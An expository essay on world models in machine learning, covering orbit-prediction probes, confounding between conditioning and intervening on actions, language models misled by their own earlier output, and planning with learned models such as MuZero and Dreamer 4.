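In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They tested it with what they call an inductive-bias probe, which involves giving a trained model a small amount of data for a new task and checking how it generalises. If the answers in the new task depend only on the state (here, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), a model that works from the state should give similar answers for similar states. They made 100 such datasets and trained the model further on each. It often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

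They also trained the model to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law each time.

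The comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer saw only positions. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so when the sun is far heavier, the orbit barely depends on that mass, and the model could not have learned to infer it from orbits. But the distance can be calculated directly from the coordinates, and the model did not learn how the force depends on distance either.

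*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the positions were encoded. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. With a long context, their transformer predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited the context to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Both methods can predict orbits, so the data alone did not determine which one the model learned.

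Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. They gave boards arbitrary labels, trained models on a few examples and checked whether two move sequences that lead to the same board received the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello games gave matching labels 70% of the time, compared with 71% for a transformer that had never seen a game. When they trained a Mamba model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, which suits the task of predicting the next move.

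### An average over what the text leaves out

As in Greenblatt's example of the satirical news item, a prediction has to cover every situation that fits the text. If z stands for everything relevant that a transcript leaves out, the best possible prediction is

P(next | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next | text, z)

This is an average, with each situation weighted by its probability given the text. For example, the error rate of one in ten in the key game might itself be an average. Suppose half of the transcripts come from a machine that is always right and half from a faulty machine that is wrong one time in five, and the transcripts do not show which machine printed them. After one "Nothing there" under the mat, the probability of a second one is 1 on the good machine and 0.68 on the faulty one. A perfectly trained model gives 0.84, which is wrong for both machines but is the best prediction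 possible from the text.

The average also depends on where the training text came from. If nine out of ten transcripts came from the good machine, the model would give about 0.97. Someone who then used the model to simulate the faulty machine would get reports that agree with each other too often.

If two looks under the mat give different reports, the transcript must come from the faulty machine, and a good model's predictions should change. The belief state therefore has to include which machine produced the transcript as well as where the key is. Shai and colleagues make the same point about people: a model must infer both the kind of user and that user's current state from the context. But context cannot distinguish two situations that always produce the same text.

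### What log loss rewards

Tracking a fact about the state lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how much the fact changes the probabilities of later tokens and how often those tokens occur in training. In the key game, using the first report lowers the loss on a second look under the mat by 0.22. If only one game in a thousand includes a second look, this lowers the average loss by 0.0002 per game, and the model may never learn to do it. If no player ever looks twice, using the first report does not change the loss. The loss on recorded games is therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicts replies to commands that players rarely type. Researchers have to measure that by running the real game alongside the model.

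Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for such gaps. Their programs choose legal chess moves that steer a model towards a position where it will predict an illegal move. Few ordinary games reach these positions, so a model's average accuracy on those games may not reveal the failures.

Log loss also does not test whether a model stores the state in a form it can use for other tasks. To encourage this, Teoh and colleagues add a second penalty that trains the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk taxi models, one trained with this penalty. A probe that predicts which intersection each turn leads to was right 94.8% of the time with the penalty and 81.9% without it. Success on rides with detours hardly changed, at 78.5% and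 77.5%.

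## Can the model separate a writer's choices from the world's responses?

So far, the players of the key game have known only what their transcripts show. Suppose instead that the transcripts are walkthroughs by writers who know where the key is. They type "look under mat" when it is under the mat and "look in vase" when it is in the vase, so the first look always finds it. A model trained on these transcripts gives "You find a key." a probability of 1 after either command. This prediction is always right for walkthroughs, but a player who doesn't know where the key is would find it under the mat only half the time.

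The model has learned a joint distribution of commands and replies, in which the command is a clue to where the key is. *Conditioning* on an action uses it as such a clue. *Intervening* treats the action as set from outside, so it is not evidence about its causes. Researchers write the probability of an observation as P(o|a) when conditioning and P(o|do(a)) when intervening. The two are equal if there is no *confounder*, which is a hidden influence on both the action and the observation, such as the location of the key.

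Real collections of transcripts usually mix informed and uninformed writers. Suppose that a share q of the players know nothing and choose at random, while the rest know where the key is. Both kinds of player begin with the mat half of the time, so the command does not reveal which kind is playing. The frequency in the data is

P(find key | look under mat) = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

With q = 0.2, a well-trained model gives success a probability of 0.9. The correct probability for an uninformed player is 0.5, whatever q is. Training on more transcripts of the same kind only brings the model's prediction closer to 0.9.

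People often act on things they do not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who can tell when a stock is about to rise. In the trader's records, every purchase and sale leads to a profit. A model that learns from the records will predict a profit from any trade, including one it picked at random.

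### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed the problem with a simple game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows which is which opens the box with the prize. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box the expert opens and o what is inside it. A model is trained on records of a and o, which don't include θ.

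As a predictor of the expert, the model works well. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert has opened box 1 it infers where the prize is by Bayes' rule:

P(θ=1|a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2, respectively. The model therefore correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

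Now the model generates the choice of box. It draws box 1 at random, and the choice becomes part of the text. The same calculation then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if the model had drawn that instead. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

To treat the choice as an intervention, one removes the expert's policy from the calculation, since whoever chose the box did not know θ. The choice then leaves the belief about θ where it was, at ½ for each box. The prediction comes from the back-door formula, which averages over the hidden variable with the probabilities it had before the action:

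P(prize|do(a=1)) = Σ_θ P(prize|θ, a=1) × P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Conditioning uses the same sum with the weights P(θ|a=1), which are 1 and 0, and gets 1.

In a longer game, self-delusion can outweigh evidence from the world. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, but the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is. A model that conditions on both its own pull and the loss therefore raises the probability that arm 3 is best from 1/5 to 1/3. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 1/13.

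The conditioning model settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls, while the intervening model ended up mostly on the best arm in all three of its runs. Six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it. Conditioning on a desired outcome, such as a high return, can cause a similar error.

### One set of transcripts, two games

The back-door formula requires knowledge of what caused what, which transcripts alone may not supply. In a second version of the key game, the computer could wait for the first command and put the key wherever the player looks. Its transcripts would be identical to the walkthroughs of the original game. But looking under the mat would always find the key, so P(find key|do(look under mat)) would be 1 instead of the original ½. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about the boxes, where conditioning would give the right answer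 if the choice of box determined where the prize went. A model that has seen only the transcripts has no basis for preferring one version of the game to the other.

Control theory usually avoids the issue through its notation. Ortega and colleagues remark that it leaves the controller out of the probability model and treats the action as an index that picks one probability distribution from a family. Choosing an index is not a random event, so the choice cannot be evidence about anything.

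This protects the engineer's calculations but not an estimate from somebody else's records. If the state in the counting formula n(s, a, s') / n(s, a) includes the location of the key, the formula gives the right dynamics even for walkthroughs. If the state includes only what the game has printed, the formula gives 1. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that dynamics models that predict only part of the observation have the same fault, because the part they leave out can influence both the actions and what follows. An agent that plans with such a model can choose badly. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) describes the same danger in learning from demonstrations by people who can see more than the learner.

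### When conditioning does no harm

If the text contains everything that influenced the action, conditioning on the action gives the same prediction as intervening on it. For example, if a walkthrough begins with "The key is in the vase," the command "look in vase" adds no information about the key, and a model that has learned the game can predict that "look under mat" will fail. In chess and Othello, the list of moves determines the board and both players see all of it, so neither has private knowledge of the position that could confound its dynamics.

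A context can also be informative enough without containing everything. Suppose each transcript contains several games by the same player, with q still 0.2. If the first look fails in the first game, the player must be uninformed, and the model correctly gives the first look in the second game a 0.5 probability of succeeding. But if an uninformed player guesses correctly in the first game, the probability that the player is uninformed falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the prediction for the second game rises from 0.9 to 0.94. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small where observations reveal the hidden facts, and large where observations are ambiguous and the model cannot collect more.

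Large collections of text help here because they often show who is writing. If some transcripts are titled "Walkthrough" and others "My first attempt", log loss rewards a model for predicting 1 under the first title and 0.5 under the second. A user could then get the right dynamics for an uninformed player by supplying the second title, but only if the training text includes enough transcripts from uninformed players.

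Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested a remedy of this kind on simulated shoppers. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. The model's purchase rate rose with the price and then fell, whereas in a survey of 991 Americans, fewer people bought as the price went up. When asked to fill in what the customer had paid last time, or what a competing product cost, the model also gave higher figures at higher prices. It was using the price as evidence about the shop and the customer, which is reasonable for ordinary shopping records but wrong for an experiment that changes only the price.

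Gui and Toubia then changed the prompt to explain that the price had been drawn at random. The average error in the purchase probabilities fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer, so the explanation may not account for the whole drop. They also tried adding the hidden facts to the prompt. When they stated the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Stating the competitor's price removed one confounder, but it also emphasized a fact that real shoppers often do not check.

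### Training with an expert at hand

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions. It needs the real environment and an expert who knows the hidden facts. In the key game, each step would go as follows:

1. The model gives its probabilities for the next command and draws one.
2. The expert reveals which command they would have typed, and the model receives a log loss on that command. The expert's command has no effect on the game.
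3. The game replies to the model's own command, and the model receives a log loss on the reply.

The researchers call the second step *counterfactual teaching*, because it penalises the model according to what the expert would have done. They call the third step *factual teaching*.

At the start of the game, the expert names the mat half the time, so the model learns to give it a probability of ½. The model chooses without knowing where the key is, so "look under mat" also succeeds half the time. If there is nothing under the mat, the expert always names the vase, and the model learns to look there next. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model, with enough training, learns the interventional probabilities for both commands and replies.

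Pretraining uses only transcripts, without access to the expert or the game. If the model samples "look under mat" where the writer of the transcript typed "look in vase", the transcript does not contain the game's reply to the model's command. A reply from another transcript does not help, because the key may have been somewhere else in that game. The difficulty remains even if the data include every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues call learning a policy from recordings alone an open problem, and suggest that it requires assumptions about what the confounders are. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) similarly points out that formulas like the back-door formula use hidden variables that a learner with only recorded data cannot access.

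Imitation has a limit even when an expert is present. Suppose the porch also has a note giving the key's location, and the player has time for only one search. An uninformed player should read the note first. The expert already knows where the key is and never reads the note, so counterfactual teaching will never make the model read it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes this as a general failure of imitation when the expert has private information, and two papers from November 2026 report related problems. In *RAIL* (2026), a better-informed teacher corrected a student program in situations the student had reached by itself, but the mismatch in information remained. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a teacher that sees an enlarged detail of an image while the student sees the whole picture. The student can copy the teacher's answers but can't learn from them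 how to find the detail.

### The model's own words as evidence

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer corrects it twice, and it goes back to cheeseburgers each time the customer asks again. In human text, someone who states what is on a menu has usually seen it, so once the model's guess is in the conversation, it looks like a statement by someone who knows. Douglas and colleagues give a similar explanation for a model that guesses the author of a research paper and then builds on its guess.

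Conditioning on earlier output can be correct. If a model invents a character with blue eyes, the eyes should stay blue, and in a walkthrough where the model writes both the commands and the replies, the player should always find the key. It is a mistake when the text has to match something outside it, such as a real menu, or when the replies come from the real game.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced a stretch of human text with either random tokens or fluent text from a language model, then measured the log loss on the next human token. The fluent text raised the loss more, which fits this account. Random tokens are unlikely to come from any writer, so a model can learn little from them, but a fluent passage that the writer didn't write misleads it about what the writer will say next.

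Mistakes can also be evidence about the writer's competence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding a number from a list at each turn. The researchers changed a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the conversation to be wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text continues an error-prone writer's record with more errors.

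In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the earlier turns of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on a set of geometry problems fell by an average of 37%. On controversial questions, the models normally departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time. They reversed it in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed that view.

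Mistaken inference does not explain all of these results. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them it was wrong. If the models had used the attempt only as evidence about the answer, this warning should have cancelled its effect. Most of them still did worse than with no attempt in the prompt. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the failed one in structure, which suggests that they were copying its patterns despite the warning. With an instruction to check the attempt but no warning that it was wrong, one failed attempt lowered GPT-5's scores on four sets of competition problems by at most about 6 percentage points, and those of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B by 27 to 38.

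One precaution is to show a model less of its own output. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries, and its next reply was often as good or better. In one conversation, a user asked for a chart made with one statistical method and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its earlier code, it carried over a setting that did not belong in the new program, but it wrote the program correctly without that code.

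A model could instead learn to treat its own tokens differently from other people's. Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of each token as two separate symbols, one for when it is observed and one for when it is an intervention. Chat formats already mark the assistant's turns. There is also some evidence that models can detect words they did not choose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked about it, and the model called it an accident. When they also added a representation of that word to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant the word. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier activations. However, a model that can distinguish its own words may still treat them as evidence.

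### Training on the model's own games

Douglas and colleagues prove that a model loses this kind of confounding if it trains on the results of its own actions. Their argument compares two averages over the hidden facts h:

- From the expert's records, the model learns Σ_h P(o|a, h) × P(h|a).
- From its own games, it learns Σ_h P(o|a, h) × P(h).

The second is the back-door formula. The model chose its actions without access to the hidden facts h, so in these games the actions carry no information about h. The model never needs access to h, but the real environment must set h anew and supply the replies. If the model also writes the replies, the new data repeat its errors. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about models trained on web text written by earlier models.

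To test the idea, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on a game with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five had a random one. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens once a player has flipped the last few switches. In a smaller version with three random switches, it predicted success with near certainty after trying only four of the eight possible combinations. Further training on its own games, with their real outcomes, reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so correcting the dynamics did not make it a much better player, at least in this game. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained only on random play had a success rate of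 0.05%.

Nobody has run an equally direct test on a large language model, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected by errors in their earlier answers. This training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The models' earlier reasoning was also removed from the conversation, so they worked out each turn afresh, which may have helped. But the models Cheng and colleagues tested were also reasoning models, and most were affected. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning gave little protection against errors in the context. Adding deliberate errors to the training prompts raised accuracy by 43% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors appeared as the model's own earlier answers. However, it did not reliably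 make models better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

None of these methods trains the model to predict an environment's replies, but some developers of text world models now collect data suited to this. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains a text world model on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. *MLE-World* (2026) uses runs by five different agents and keeps the failed runs, partly because a world model can lose accuracy when an unfamiliar agent acts.

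If nothing in the text distinguishes walkthroughs from the model's own games, their proportions matter. In the key game, an equal mixture (q = 0.5) would lead the model to predict success with a probability of 0.75. To get within 0.05 of the correct figure, 90% of the games would have to come from uninformed players. Titles or other labels would avoid this. Gui and Toubia found a similar benefit when they trained GPT-4o mini on their survey and on Amazon shopping records that included only purchases. The model's average error on new products fell from 0.233 to 0.120 when the prompts mentioned the survey's random prices, nearly as low as the 0.113 they obtained without the Amazon records.

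## What does a world model need in order to guide action?

A model of the key game can get the wording of a reply wrong without harming the agent's play, but the agent may lose if the model is wrong about which command opens the door. Log loss penalises both kinds of error by the same rule, even though which errors matter depends on how the agent uses the model.

### Search, imagined experience and training inside the model

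An agent can use a model to practice before it acts, as well as to search for a good plan when it has to decide. Suppose an agent has played 100 real games and fitted a model to them. It can then play thousands of imagined games against the model and learn from them as if they were real. Researchers call this Dyna-style learning, after a design that Richard Sutton published around 1990, in which the agent alternates between real and imagined steps. Some recent agents do all their reinforcement learning inside a model fitted to recorded data. This suits robots and other machines that could do damage while half trained. The finished policy can then act without consulting the model.

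MuZero, a program for playing games, relies on search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor AlphaZero had the rules of its board games built in, but MuZero had to learn a model of each game. Its network has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
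- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, which is an estimate of the future reward from there.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows one path through the tree to a position it has not yet examined, calculates that position with the dynamics function, and uses the position's predicted value to update the estimates along the path. Promising moves receive more simulations. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks a move at random, with probabilities that depend on how many simulations began with each move.

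For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the actions into the dynamics function for K = 5 steps. The loss, apart from a term that keeps the weights small, is

Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k)]

Here r_k, v_k and p_k are the predicted reward, value and policy after k steps. The targets are the real reward u, the later outcome z (in a board game, who won) and the move probabilities π that the search produced. No term compares the hidden state with the board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that does not help predict those three quantities.

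MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, and its median Atari score, relative to human testers, was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier model-free program. In Go, search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with AlphaZero's perfect model, even at ten seconds per move, although searches in training had taken only about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

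Dreamer 4 predicts far more. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play in Minecraft, a game of mining and building, without any access to the game itself. The test was to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress video frames. Another learned to predict each compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, by removing noise that the researchers had added.
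2. The researchers extended the second network to predict players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks.
3. The policy played imagined games inside the model, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the predicted reward.

In 1,000 real one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find a diamond after training only on recordings. For comparison, a policy that started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, and learned to imitate the same players made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagined practice helped Dreamer 4 most with the hardest items, but it still found diamonds far less often than experienced players do.

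### Models that predict only values

MuZero's success raises the question of how much a model can leave out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer it with a calculation that many planning methods repeat. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, the calculation is

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s')]

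where π supplies the action a, the dynamics supply the next state s', and γ is the discount factor. It adds the reward for one step to the discounted value of the state that follows, and takes the average. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets.

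For example, suppose the door in the key game leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and reaching either is worth 1. Ignoring discounting, opening the door is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. A model that always predicts the red room also gives 1, so an agent can plan well with it. But its log loss is infinite whenever the blue room appears, because it gives that room a probability of 0.

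Suppose the task then changes so that only the blue room is worth anything. Opening the door is really worth ½, but the model gives it a value of 0, so the agent may not look for the key.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this problem shrinks as the model has to serve more policies and value functions. In a game with 10 states and 2 actions, a table of the dynamics has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. If the rewards are known, the number of independent ways in which a value-equivalent table can still differ from the true one is at most

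|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent value functions. Two policies, one for each action, are enough to cover all possible policies. Each independent value function then lowers the limit by 20, and ten of them leave only the true dynamics.

A model with limited capacity benefits from predicting less. Grimm and colleagues show that the model with the lowest log loss in a restricted class may not be value equivalent, even when another model in the class is. In two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, they trained some limited-capacity models to minimize log loss and others for value equivalence. Planning with those trained for value equivalence generally earned more reward, especially when capacity was lowest.

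The method requires knowing which values matter. MuZero learns this from the game's rewards and its own search. Pretraining a language model involves no rewards, so it provides no signal that the door matters more than the weather on the porch.

A world model can also leave out too much. A network that predicts its own internal representation of the future can make its predictions perfect by giving every situation the same representation, but those predictions are useless for choosing actions. Low prediction error therefore does not guarantee that a representation is what Zhu calls *control-sufficient*, meaning that an agent that receives only the representation can do as well as one that receives the full history.

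### When lower loss means worse decisions

A model that predicts everything can still be accurate mainly on details that matter little for choosing an action. Suppose that the game's reply to a command is 100 tokens long, with 99 tokens describing the porch and one indicating whether the door opened. Two models predict this reply, with loss measured in bits (base-2 logarithms).

- Model A gives each of the 99 descriptive tokens a probability of 1 and the correct door token a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit.
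- Model B loses 0.1 bit on each descriptive token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.93. It gives the correct door token 0.99. Its loss is 99 × 0.1 + 0.01, or about 9.9 bits.

Suppose an agent has to choose between "push door" and "pull door", only one of which works. Model A gives both a 0.5 chance of success, so the agent can only guess. Model B gives 0.99 to the right command and 0.01 to the wrong one, so the agent chooses correctly. A developer who compares losses would still choose model A, because its loss is much lower.

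Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and looked for it in two standard control tasks. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. Likelihood is the probability a model gives to real outcomes, so higher likelihood means lower log loss. On data from expert runs, agents tended to earn more when their models had higher likelihood. On data that covered the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear relationship.

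They also built an extreme case from a cart model that led to a reward of 176. They used an optimiser to change the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, so as to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The agent's planned actions looked much the same except at one moment. This shows that a model can have a good likelihood and still guide action poorly, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. A 2023 survey of later work, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of actions.

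As one remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations close to an expert's trajectory, and agents learned to balance the pole from fewer examples. The method requires a good trajectory in advance. A model trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the agent sometimes strayed from it and the model could not predict what would happen next.

Mismatch would disappear in a perfect model. If the text so far determines whether the door opens, a model with the lowest possible loss also predicts that correctly. In the example, all of A's remaining loss is on the door token, so further training can reduce the loss only by improving that prediction. Real models never reach this point on all their text, and their predictions of description can still improve a great deal.

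### Actions that are rare in the data

An agent that compares commands also needs predictions for commands that players rarely type. A model can get these predictions wrong and still have a low loss on recorded games, because those games contain few such commands.

Lambert and colleagues trace part of objective mismatch to gaps in the training data. Engineers usually identify a system by running experiments across its whole range, whereas a learning agent collects most of its data along routes to its goal. When the researchers trained cart models on this goal-directed data, accuracy on the rest of the range soon fell as training continued. Text probably has similar gaps, since people seldom write down the results of actions that nobody had a reason to take.

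Hafner and colleagues found a related failure in Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. They had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several models. The player completed 5 in the larger version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, this model often filled in large structures that the player had not built. The researchers call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to poor modeling of the game's mechanics. It could also happen because the model predicts what players usually do next and gives too little weight to what this player did. The player completed 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4, although its context covers only 9.6 seconds and inventory items sometimes changed.

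A model may need few examples of actions if it has seen plenty of the world. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all the video but included the players' actions for only part of it. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for a model trained with no actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, the model scored 76% and 80% in two other regions that look very different. The keyboard and mouse controls were the same in those regions, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a model can handle kinds of action missing from the labelled data.

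A dynamics model trained mostly on successful recordings would also generate overly optimistic futures. The researchers needed such recordings to teach the policy, so they made half of the training data recordings in which players completed a task. They trained the dynamics only on the other half, a uniform sample of all the play. They also hid the policy's current task from the part of the network that predicts the video, so that assigning the task of finding a diamond could not make a diamond more likely to appear. Both precautions guard against the confusion between conditioning and intervening that affects models of walkthroughs.

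### Errors over many steps

A planner often relies on rollouts of many steps. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and a rollout never recovers from a mistake, the chance that the rollout is still right after 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Raising that chance to 0.95 would require about 99.9% accuracy at each step.

Both assumptions matter a lot. If a mistaken rollout has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, about 91% of rollouts are correct at step 50. In the key game, a model that misplaces the key may recover when a later line gives its true location. In other cases one error makes the next more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found when they put wrong answers into a model's earlier turns. A rollout can also get a detail wrong, such as the colour of the vase, and still end with the right command.

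*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems, but designers have several ways to limit them. MuZero trains on five-step rollouts of its own hidden states, so its loss includes errors that build up over those steps. Its search uses a value estimate instead of simulating every move to the end of the game. Dreamer 4 also uses a value estimate beyond its imagined horizon.

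Hafner and colleagues made two further changes to keep long videos stable. Many image generators learn to predict the difference between a clean image and noise. The researchers found that this can leave small errors that accumulate from frame to frame, so they had Dreamer 4 predict the clean compressed frame instead. When the model generates video, they also add a little noise to the earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its output. Ordinary language model pretraining has no equivalent of this or of MuZero's five-step loss.

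### A planner that finds the model's mistakes

A planner chooses the action with the best predicted outcome, so it may choose an action because the model overrates it. Suppose an agent without a key considers 100 commands, none of which will open the door, and the model independently has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting success for each. The probability that at least one command looks successful is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. If one does, the agent picks it and fails to open the door, even though the model is right about 99% of commands on average.

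More search makes this worse. An agent that searches 1,000 useless commands is almost certain to find one that the model overrates. Reinforcement learning inside a model has the same effect over a longer period, because it strengthens any behaviour that the model rewards by mistake.

If the agent tries the overrated command in the real environment and it fails, the failure becomes training data that can correct the model's error. MuZero improves in this way because it trains on games in which its own search chose the moves. Dreamer 4 has only recordings of players, so it cannot. Hafner and colleagues therefore keep a copy of the policy that imitates the players, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. This keeps the agent mostly within situations where the model has data, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the players.

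### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Many successful agents have no explicit dynamics model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions such an agent contains one anyway, in the sense that someone else can calculate the dynamics from its choices. Their theorem makes three sets of assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state.
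- The agent accepts goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals. For the climb that succeeds 75% of the time, one goal is to press a left-hand button and then succeed in at most k of the next 100 climbs. The other is to press a right-hand button and then succeed in more than k. A good agent presses the right-hand button when k is 60, because more than 60 successes are likely, and the left-hand button when k is 90. Its choice switches at about k = 75, which gives an estimate of 75/100 for the climb's probability of success. Someone who repeats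 this for every state, action and next state can reconstruct the dynamics from the agent's first moves alone.

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the climb, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.065, and it shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. Such an agent can choose the climb more likely to succeed without an estimate of either climb's chance of success.

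An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions tested agents trained on random trajectories of different lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because an agent that can tell whether 75 successes in 100 climbs is more likely than not has, in effect, answered a question about the probability of a climb. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events. With the same n and δ, the estimate for a transition with a true probability of 0.001 can be off by nearly 0.005, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be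 badly wrong about the probability of a rare disaster.

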